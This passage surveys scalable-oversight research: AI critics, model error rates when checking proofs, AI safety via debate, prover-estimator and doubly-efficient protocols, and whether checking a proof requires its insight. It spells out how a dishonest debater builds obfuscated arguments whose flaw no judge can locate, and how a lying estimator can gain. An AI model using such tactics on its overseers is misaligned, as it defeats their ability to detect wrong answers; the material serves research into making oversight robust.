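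*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained partly on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63 per cent of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. So people helped mainly by filtering the model's reports, which fits the idea that judging a reported error is easier than finding one.

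Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges similar help. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also received a summary by the model o4-mini, which listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the summaries biased the judges, the researchers compared how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference. But that comparison could miss some kinds of bias, such as judges paying less attention to steps that the summary didn't mention.

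Leike suggested a way to measure whether assistance helps on tasks that have no answer key, and credited the idea to William Saunders, the William_S of the 2019 post:

1. Take a real question and a model's answer to it.
2. Make a copy of the answer with a subtle flaw in it, and discard copies whose flaw people find easily.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, without the other for comparison.
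4. Give some evaluators the assistance and others none, at random, and compare how often they find the planted flaw.

The test requires knowing only that the copy is worse than the original answer, not whether the original was right. A member of the audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to detect edits rather than flaws. An assistant might recognise the sort of mistake a model makes when asked for one. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out. Another listener noticed that people seemed to find the supposedly subtle flaws more easily than the flaws in ordinary AI-written summaries. Leike replied that people may plant flaws that aren't hard to find, which would make a critic look better than it is.

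### Natural errors in olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify uses errors that models made on their own rather than planted ones. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent olympiad problems and collected 200 unedited solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review. The annotation round alone took an average of 90 minutes per solution, which gives some idea of how much searching is involved. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were incorrect, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

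The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. Each checker saw the whole solution and gave a verdict on every step, and a solution passed only if all its steps did. These are the error rates of five of them, in per cent:

| Checker | Flawed steps passed | Sound steps flagged | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
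| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3 | 5.5 | 20.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 2.5 | 41.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 1.8 | 79.7 | 2.4 |

The weak checkers raised few false alarms because they rarely flagged anything. GPT-4.1 passed nearly everything, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was sound. One should always ask for both error rates, because a checker that never finds a flaw will still have a perfect record on sound proofs. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in 2025, and the best error rates are probably lower now.

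GPT-5's results also show that multiplying error rates can be too pessimistic. The solutions had about nine steps on average, so if its false alarms had been independent and evenly spread, it would have rejected around 42 per cent of the sound solutions. It rejected only six of the 42 sound solutions, or about 14 per cent, so false alarms evidently cluster. Some fall on sound steps in solutions that contain an error elsewhere, and one mistaken objection can lead a checker to flag every later step that relies on the same point. The 64 per cent figure for 50-step arguments would also be lower with clustering, although nobody has measured by how much.

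A correct rejection doesn't always mean the checker found the right flaw. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the reported scores imply that the first step it flagged was the first real error in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either raised a false alarm too early or missed the original mistake and caught a later one. This makes no difference to a simple accept-or-reject decision, but it matters if someone will review the critique or the proposer will use it to repair the argument.

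Pandit and colleagues also tested two ways of using more computation. Letting a model reason for longer helped a lot. It raised gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a score that averages accuracy on sound and flawed steps and penalises a checker for neglecting either. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by a smaller model barely helped. They suggest this is because a checker has to follow a proof from one step to the next, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one.

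Majority voting is also a poor way to search for flaws. Suppose a quick reading has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw. Among 15 independent readings, a majority will notice it only 5 per cent of the time, but at least one will notice it more than 99 per cent of the time. It would make more sense to collect every complaint and have someone check each one, as in the rule with the second checker, although the list would include more false alarms.

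The researchers find it somewhat encouraging that, when the three models judged their own solutions, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. But a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so the comparison mainly shows that the models did better than approving everything.

### Models judging their own proofs

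Dekoninck and colleagues tested how well models judge whole proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3 per cent of 292 proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. A majority vote over five readings raised this to 90.8 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the proofs were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 64 per cent, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 61.4 per cent. The overall figure doesn't show how many of GPT-5's mistakes were false acceptances and how many were false rejections, which matters for using it to train a proposer.

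Giving the models a correct solution to the problem didn't help much. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3 to 89.0 per cent, and none of the changes for other models was statistically significant. Apparently, a checker can know one valid solution and still not know where a different one goes wrong. A tree of people would still have to search the proposer's argument for errors, even if they had the official solution.

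Comparing proofs with one another worked better than judging them separately. The researchers had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then choose the best. Without selection, a proof was correct 26 per cent of the time. Scoring each proof separately raised this to 36 per cent, and ranking them through one-to-one comparisons raised it to 47 per cent. The winning proof may still be wrong, because all eight may be flawed.

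The most troubling result for iterated amplification is that models often judge their own work less accurately than other models' work. Of four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested, three were least accurate on proofs they had written themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6 per cent of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4 per cent of its own. The exception was Qwen3-235B, which did slightly better on its own proofs than on the others'. When Pandit and colleagues had models check individual steps, Gemini missed more of its own errors than of GPT-5's or Claude's. In William_S's procedure, the evaluator M2 consists of copies of M1, the model that wrote the argument. Whatever leads M1 to make a mistake may also lead its copies to overlook it, however many of them read the proof.

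## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. The 120° rotation shows that the seven-claim proof about the plane contains a mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake is in claim 1. A checker can reread all seven claims to look for it, but if an argument has a thousand claims, a person with a decisive reason to reject the conclusion may still be unable to say which step is wrong.

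### Letting an opponent pick the step

Debate trains a model to look for that step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training in iterated amplification may never reach an error deep in a large tree of subquestions, whereas in debate the opposing model is rewarded for leading the judge to it.

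"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare the beaches or the February weather. A debate follows a single line of argument, and if both models always choose their strongest reply, how that line ends is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow.

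Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about how much debate could expand the range of questions that a weak judge, one who can do only quick computations, can settle. With one model proposing solutions, the judge can settle any question whose solution is quick to check, such as a Sudoku. With two models debating over many rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

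Suppose, for example, that a model answers that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must also split its total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the opponent identifies a wrong one. The model then splits that count in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and test whether that number is prime.

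The theorem assumes optimal play by models with unlimited computing power. In every round, the opponent must know which half contains the error, so it must be able to count the primes itself. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies. They said debate's usefulness depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that experiments would have to test. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also criticises the step from the PSPACE theorem to supervising real models, and argues that oversight research should focus on learning.

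### Debates about icebergs

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules. Dishonest debaters steered away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the researchers made both sides list explicit claims. Debaters also used ambiguous wording and chose its meaning later, so the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier, without knowledge of how the debate has gone since.

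They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew had a false conclusion, but in which neither could find the error. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
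3. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many relevant false claims to build on. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Honest arguments often looked much the same. In two of them, the debaters had filled in less than half of the claim tree and had around 30 claims. Their biggest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was over whether a probability was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Asking whether an argument reflects how the debater reached the answer doesn't help, because honest experts also often have to construct a separate argument for the judge.

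Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example using RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify which claims were false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than following the proof that the test works. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

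### One false step among a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion holds only if every step is true. Both debaters know that exactly one step is false, but neither has any idea which. To them, each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, although the argument has no chance of being sound.

Recursion makes the part under discussion look better at every stage. Suppose the debaters divide the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps, then divide one block into ten groups of ten, and finally choose a single step:

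| Part under discussion | Chance that it is sound | The same part of a fully sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whole argument | 0% | 100% |
| One block of 100 steps | 90% | 100% |
| One group of 10 steps | 99% | 100% |
| One step | 99.9% | 100% |

When the debate reaches a single step, the judge has to distinguish a 99.9 per cent chance that the step is correct from certainty. If whoever is right about that step wins, the person defending the false argument wins 999 debates in 1,000.

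Barnes and Christiano had already changed the scoring so that debaters could state probabilities. Under a simple rule, a debater who claims 99.99 per cent wins 98 times out of 100 against one who correctly says 98 per cent. A scoring rule that penalises overconfidence removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't help the honest debater find the false step.

As with the 50-step argument, a random checker would have to check 90 per cent of the 1,000 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the error. If the conclusion failed only when at least 100 steps were false, 22 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for random recursion to find a flaw. They thought that such arguments couldn't justify many important decisions, and that this problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

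### Writing out every step

One reply is to avoid recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest model's work stays manageable even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent predicts how a person would judge each step and names one that it expects a person to reject. The human judge looks only at that step.

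For the 1,000-step argument, the opponent makes 1,000 predictions and the human makes one judgement. The opponent can find the flaw because it is now in a step that someone can recognise as false by reading it. No one can tell whether "RSA-2048 has no factor below X" is false by reading it, so the proposer would have to write out separate checks for an enormous number of possible factors, up to around 10^308, and couldn't finish the false argument.

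The same requirement rules out some true arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in the model's own version but far too long for the model to write in a version people can judge. The proof also assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately. The paper leaves open whether similar protocols could work when people answer some questions incorrectly.

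Uncertain judgements add another difficulty. Suppose a proposer model reviews studies on caffeine and learning, excludes one because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so this version of the theorem requires that if no probability of a human answer changes by more than a small amount δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K². In an argument where 1,000 nearly certain steps must all hold, lowering each probability by 0.0001 lowers the chance that they all hold by almost 0.1, so K is close to 1,000. K² is then about a million, and it would take less effort to have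 people read all the steps. Ignoring constant factors, the protocol saves human effort on 1,000 steps only if K is below about 32, the square root of 1,000.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to recursion but no longer required the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then chooses a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last claim. In each round, the prover earns a reward if its label is correct, and the reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

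In the 1,000-step example, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It says that exactly one of the ten blocks is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each block has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. As the prover moves to smaller parts, the estimator says 99 per cent and then 99.9 per cent. The prover can bet that the last figure is too low. It wins 0.001 in the 999 cases where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false, so on average it gains

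0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Obfuscation therefore earns the prover nothing unless it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument, so the protocol needs a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if those errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

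The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to stop supporting the drug. If these changes are spread evenly over the supporting studies, each one changes with probability (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. The conclusion then changes with certainty, so ρ is 4. It stays at about 4 however many studies there are. In an argument with ten subclaims that must all hold, a single false subclaim is enough to overturn the conclusion. If the error is equally likely to be in any of them, each subclaim has a one in ten chance of being false, so ρ is 10. With 1,000 such subclaims, ρ is 1,000.

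A low ρ makes training faster but can reward estimators for lying. With d levels of splitting, a prover that gives the right answer to an honest estimator receives 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about 0.0039 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but the estimator lies about the conclusion and gives the blocks, groups and steps the same probabilities as before. The honest prover can prove it wrong by only 0.001 at the end, so the estimator loses less by lying than by telling the truth. Setting ρ at 10 would remove this advantage, but the difference in reward that training relies on would be about one in 1,000, and the trainers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal.

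The condition excludes most long mathematical proofs and any other long argument in which every step matters. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are right, in order to avoid accepting wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this safe but less useful, and suggest that future protocols might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the estimator for the rest. The case for a transit plan may do better if several separate surveys and comparisons support it, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

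The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but no one can run the procedure for constructing it, because each step requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

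The paper's history shows how hard such errors can be to spot. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision includes the corrected definition.

### A limit on every protocol of this type

The researchers who fixed the theorem also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). After the prover splits a claim, the opponent has two options. It can show that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses at once, or it can choose a subclaim at random, using probabilities it works out from the argument's structure. It doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

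Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will reveal an error more than a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, it may be wrong about just one, and the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

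Three levels of two-thirds majorities produce 970,299 claims at the bottom, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false conclusion. About 150 debates would catch it 90 per cent of the time. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which models can query but not inspect. For an argument with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, the number of judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^d. Their bound implies that a checker needs at least 900 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time about the 1,000-step argument. That number includes the opponent's predictions of what people would say, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate,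 which reduces the human's share to almost nothing but still requires the opponent to go through every step.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, criticise debate for assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They replace the opponent with cryptographic checks on a single model. Their method for robust computations works when changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. If the result stays the same despite errors in 1 per cent of the answers, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks, though some versions need more. If the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all, which is the same obstacle debate faces.

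Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't make a long chain robust in their sense. If five people judge each of the 1,000 steps, changing three of the 5,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one step and therefore on the whole argument. The argument itself needs spare evidence, so that its conclusion still holds without any one step.

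A critic that understands the subject may still do much better than random checking. The lower bound applies to what a protocol can guarantee when it can learn about a step only by asking for a judgement on it. For example, the mathematician who asks where the proof about the plane uses the number of dimensions goes straight to claim 1. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, but they had no general way for a debater to convince a judge that an argument belonged to that class.

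### What debate experiments have tested

In the first debate experiment, two programs revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits, each trying to convince a weak classifier of its answer. Irving and colleagues report that, with six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The honest program only had to find a pixel that counted against the false answer, and a small image has few pixels to search.

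Results with written arguments have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for right and wrong answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments didn't help them answer more accurately, even when each side could rebut the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) report "some positive signs" from later experiments by Michael, Kenton, Khan and colleagues that tested debate on standard sets of questions. These experiments bear on whether a judge can use an objection once someone has made it. But an honest debater can usually find a sentence to quote when the answer is in a passage the debaters can read. The physics debates remain more relevant to obfuscation because the honest debaters there knew the conclusion was false but couldn't identify the flaw in the argument.

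## Whether judging a new informal argument requires its insight

In the physics debates, honest debaters knew that a conclusion was false but couldn't find the faulty step. Conversely, someone can check every step of a correct proof and still have no idea why it works. The logician Jeremy Avigad notes in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that this isn't unusual even among mathematicians.

A tree of people with little context might be able to check an argument's steps. If judging the argument correctly also requires the insight behind it, the tree needs an insight it couldn't have come up with, and a proposer helps only if it can convey that insight.

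### Four things to grasp about a proof

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses an old puzzle to show how hard it can be to find an idea that is easy to use. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They can't, because every domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

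Someone who reads this proof might grasp any of four things:

- What it claims. No arrangement of 31 dominoes covers the board.
- That each step follows. The dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour, and the board doesn't have 31 of each.
- Why the strategy works. The colour count comes out the same for every arrangement, so a single count rules out all of them at once.
- How anyone could have thought of it. When every attempt to build something fails, it is worth looking for a quantity that no attempt can change.

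"Insight" usually means the strategy, the discovery or both. Judging the chessboard proof correctly requires neither, because a reader who knows what the proof claims and has confirmed its steps can accept it without asking where the colours came from. Asvin G. says that finding the colours is the hard part, because each failed arrangement of dominoes shows almost nothing about whether another would work, and colour has no role in a search through arrangements.

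Philosophers require much more than this before they say that someone understands a proof. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and don't think they have understood it as long as the order seems arbitrary. He also cites Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who argue that understanding a proof requires being able to reconstruct a rational process that could have produced it. That is close to asking every reader to rediscover the idea. But these are standards for understanding, and a person who doesn't meet them may still be right about whether the theorem is true.

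### Proofs that a patient stranger can check

Avigad gives a theorem with two proofs that demand different things of a checker. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, since 65 = 8² + 1². This always works, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who can multiply out brackets can confirm the equation. The right-hand side produces −2abcd and +2abcd, which cancel, and what remains matches the left. But after this check, the result still looks like a coincidence.

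The other proof uses Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so a number is a sum of two squares exactly when it is the norm of some Gaussian integer. The theorem follows immediately because the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Avigad reports that this proof makes even experienced mathematicians feel they have grasped something. But a checker who has never met complex numbers can verify only the first proof, so the more illuminating proof is harder for her to judge.

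Proofs can even be checked by computer, without any insight into why they work. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof so that a small program, the kernel, can test each step against fixed rules. Avigad also mentions programs that settle combinatorial problems by producing proofs terabytes long, which no person could read or gain insight from.

Checking the steps of a fully written-out proof takes no insight. Harth's view that following arguments takes a limited set of skills draws on the same fact about formal logic. But formal logic supports that view only for proofs that include every step, and a proposer writing ordinary mathematical prose will leave most steps out.

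### What readers do with the gaps

In a mathematician's notes, the chessboard proof might consist only of the remark that the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. To check this, a reader has to supply the counting herself, and by then she has rebuilt the whole idea.

Mathematicians leave gaps like this on purpose, as the philosopher Don Fallis discusses in *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003). Sometimes the author has worked out the missing steps and omits them to save space, but other times the author has never worked them out and trusts that they would work. An evaluator can ask a proposer to write down steps it has already worked out. If the proposer never worked them out, it has to find that part of the proof, which may not exist.

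Gaps also make it puzzling how anyone can judge an informal proof. On a standard view that Avigad describes, an informal proof is correct if it shows that a formal one exists. But the formal proof may be enormously long, and a single error would invalidate it, so it is unclear how reading a few pages could make anyone confident that the informal proof is correct. He answers that readers become confident by understanding the proof rather than by checking it formally. His earlier article, *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021), describes habits that make this dependable. One is dividing a proof into modules that readers can understand separately, which should help a decomposed evaluator.

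William Thurston similarly claimed in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. He also wrote that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, a line Collas (2026) quotes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. This is a separate claim about the purpose of mathematics, and it could be true even if a reader with no understanding could reliably tell good proofs from bad.

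De Millo, Lipton and Perlis went further in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as they discuss it, restate it, connect it to other results and use it in their own work. They doubted that people could come to trust formal verifications of computer programs this way, since hardly anyone would want to read them. If they were right, much of the confidence in a published proof comes from years of people using its idea, and a tree of 15-minute sessions can't draw on that experience.

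For *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians judging purported proofs. When they doubted a step, they sometimes wrote a rigorous proof of it, sometimes reasoned about it informally, and sometimes just tried examples. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between neighbouring lines, which the researchers took as a sign that they were working out the unstated reason for a step. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

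These samples are small, but they suggest that experts fill gaps as they read. Most of what they fill in seems to be local. When readers look between lines 4 and 5, that is evidence that they are searching for the reason connecting those lines, not that they are rebuilding the idea behind the whole proof. Trying a few examples requires even less insight, but it can let a false step through.

Knowing the strategy matters more once a checker has found a mistake, because someone then has to decide whether the mistake is fatal. To see that a broken lemma can be replaced, you usually have to know what it was for. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that referees mathematical papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed,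 but the main conclusions survived revision. An evaluator that rejects any paper with a false step would have rejected all eleven.

The evaluator could avoid that question by sending the argument back for repair and checking the new version, but this works only if it can tell when the repairs are finished. In one case in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired an AI-assisted proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by several frontier models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify found one that affected three places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* presumably includes these cases because OSVerify did well in them, so we can infer little from them about how often it succeeds. They do suggest that even a dozen reviews that find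 no errors are weaker evidence of a correct proof than they seem.

### A step that experts could not settle

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, around 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. His proof used a theory he had developed largely alone, with a vocabulary few other mathematicians knew. For years, many number theorists could not say whether the proof was right.

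In March 2018, the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture with him. In their report, *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture*, they argued that the proof failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and keeps them carefully apart. Scholze and Stix treated identical copies as the same object, and found that the argument then no longer gave the inequality it needed. Mochizuki replied that their simplification had removed the separation between copies, which was essential to the theory. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021, but the two sides still disagreed.

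Scholze and Stix had already done what a debater has to do and picked one step, Corollary 3.12, out of a very long argument. This didn't settle the dispute, because they and Mochizuki disagreed about which simplifications the step allowed, and that depended on why the strategy was supposed to work. A checker who received the corollary with a page of context could not have judged it.

I think the right default for a training signal is for the evaluator to reject an argument like this until the proposer writes it in smaller steps, since that protects against false acceptance. If Mochizuki is right, though, this rule would also reject a proof of a famous conjecture, and a proposer trained with it would learn to avoid ideas that need a new vocabulary.

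### Being given the idea

An intermediate position is that checkers have to acquire the insight but don't have to discover it. Asvin G. has a good example in the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and people had long tried to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that every piece of land except the start and end of the walk needs an even number of bridges, because a walker who arrives by one bridge must leave by another. All four pieces in Königsberg had an odd number (five, three, three and three), and at most two of them can be the start and end, so no such walk exists. Nobody had found this idea by trying routes, but someone new to the problem can learn it in a minute and apply it to any other city.

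Euler's idea is what Asvin G. calls an explicit concept. It adds a new move, "count the bridges", that a person can describe in words. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous, only changes which moves someone tries first. A proposer can write an explicit concept into its argument, but not a feeling that took thousands of games to build. Asvin G. thinks that people become fluent even in explicit concepts mainly through many examples. Checkers who have only just read a definition will therefore apply it slowly, and may miss misuses that a specialist would notice.

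Judging an argument takes more work when its concepts rest on other concepts. In an online discussion of HCH, one commenter imagined a tree staffed by copies of Euclid, with a few hours each, and said it would be surprising if they could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In some parts of modern mathematics, just reading the definitions would take all of that time. The commenter called this speculation, and it concerns finding a proof, not checking one. If a proposer gave the Euclids a complete proof, they would no longer have to invent modular forms, the functions on which the known proof relies, but whoever checked a step about modular forms would still have to learn what they are.

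*LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well models check formal statements against their sources, reports that the main theorem of a project to formalise Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement, depends on a network of 227 items. A tool called Lean Compass picks out 14 of them for someone to check for meaning. If a newcomer needed ten minutes for each item, the whole network would take about 38 hours and the 14 would take two hours and 20 minutes, both too long for a 15-minute session. The tree could give each person one definition, but somebody would still have to judge whether the definitions together express what the theorem is supposed to mean.

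The comment about Euclid was a reply to someone who had said that the tree's builders can choose excellent people and train them, rather than use average ones. With training, people learn before the session and can use what they learned to judge many arguments. This helps with established concepts such as modular forms, but not with one the proposer has just invented, unless the trainers are willing to stop and teach it.

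A forum exchange about predicting the properties of molecules also addressed how much of the proposer's thinking has to pass to the evaluator. One participant pointed out that a network might learn a shortcut for these predictions, whereas a tree of people would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or even rediscover it. Another replied that some opaque shortcuts might simply work, but that amplification would probably have to "replicate/verify" most of the thinking that the model does implicitly. Otherwise informed oversight would be impossible, because it requires the evaluator to know whatever the proposer knows that bears on its answer.

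A lot depends on whether the tree must replicate the thinking or only verify it. If it must replicate the thinking, it needs the insight, and the proposer only makes it faster. Verifying could take much less work. For instance, the evaluator could compare the shortcut's predictions with measurements of a thousand molecules. That takes no insight, but it gives little assurance about molecules unlike those measured, and none about whether the model has some other reason for its answers.

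The forum thread *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* contains a more demanding version. One participant hoped that amplification could produce a "comprehensible" model of the world, in which people supply the optimisation that makes the model good and so understand how it works. Even this model could include unexplained regularities, such as Y tending to happen after X. People would therefore need to know what role such a fact plays in the model and how it was established, but not why it is true.

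### Handing the steps to a computer

If readers have to rebuild the idea because a proof has gaps, a proposer could be required to leave none. It would write its proof in Lean, the kernel would check every step, and nobody would need the insight to judge it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten open problems, found by an internal model with roughly $2,000 worth of computation. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

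The next release was much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own notes, that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean formalisations. The rest were informal arguments, so the release is close to a real-world trial of whether readers can judge a strong proposer's new ideas without having had those ideas themselves.

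Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems, but a later account, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

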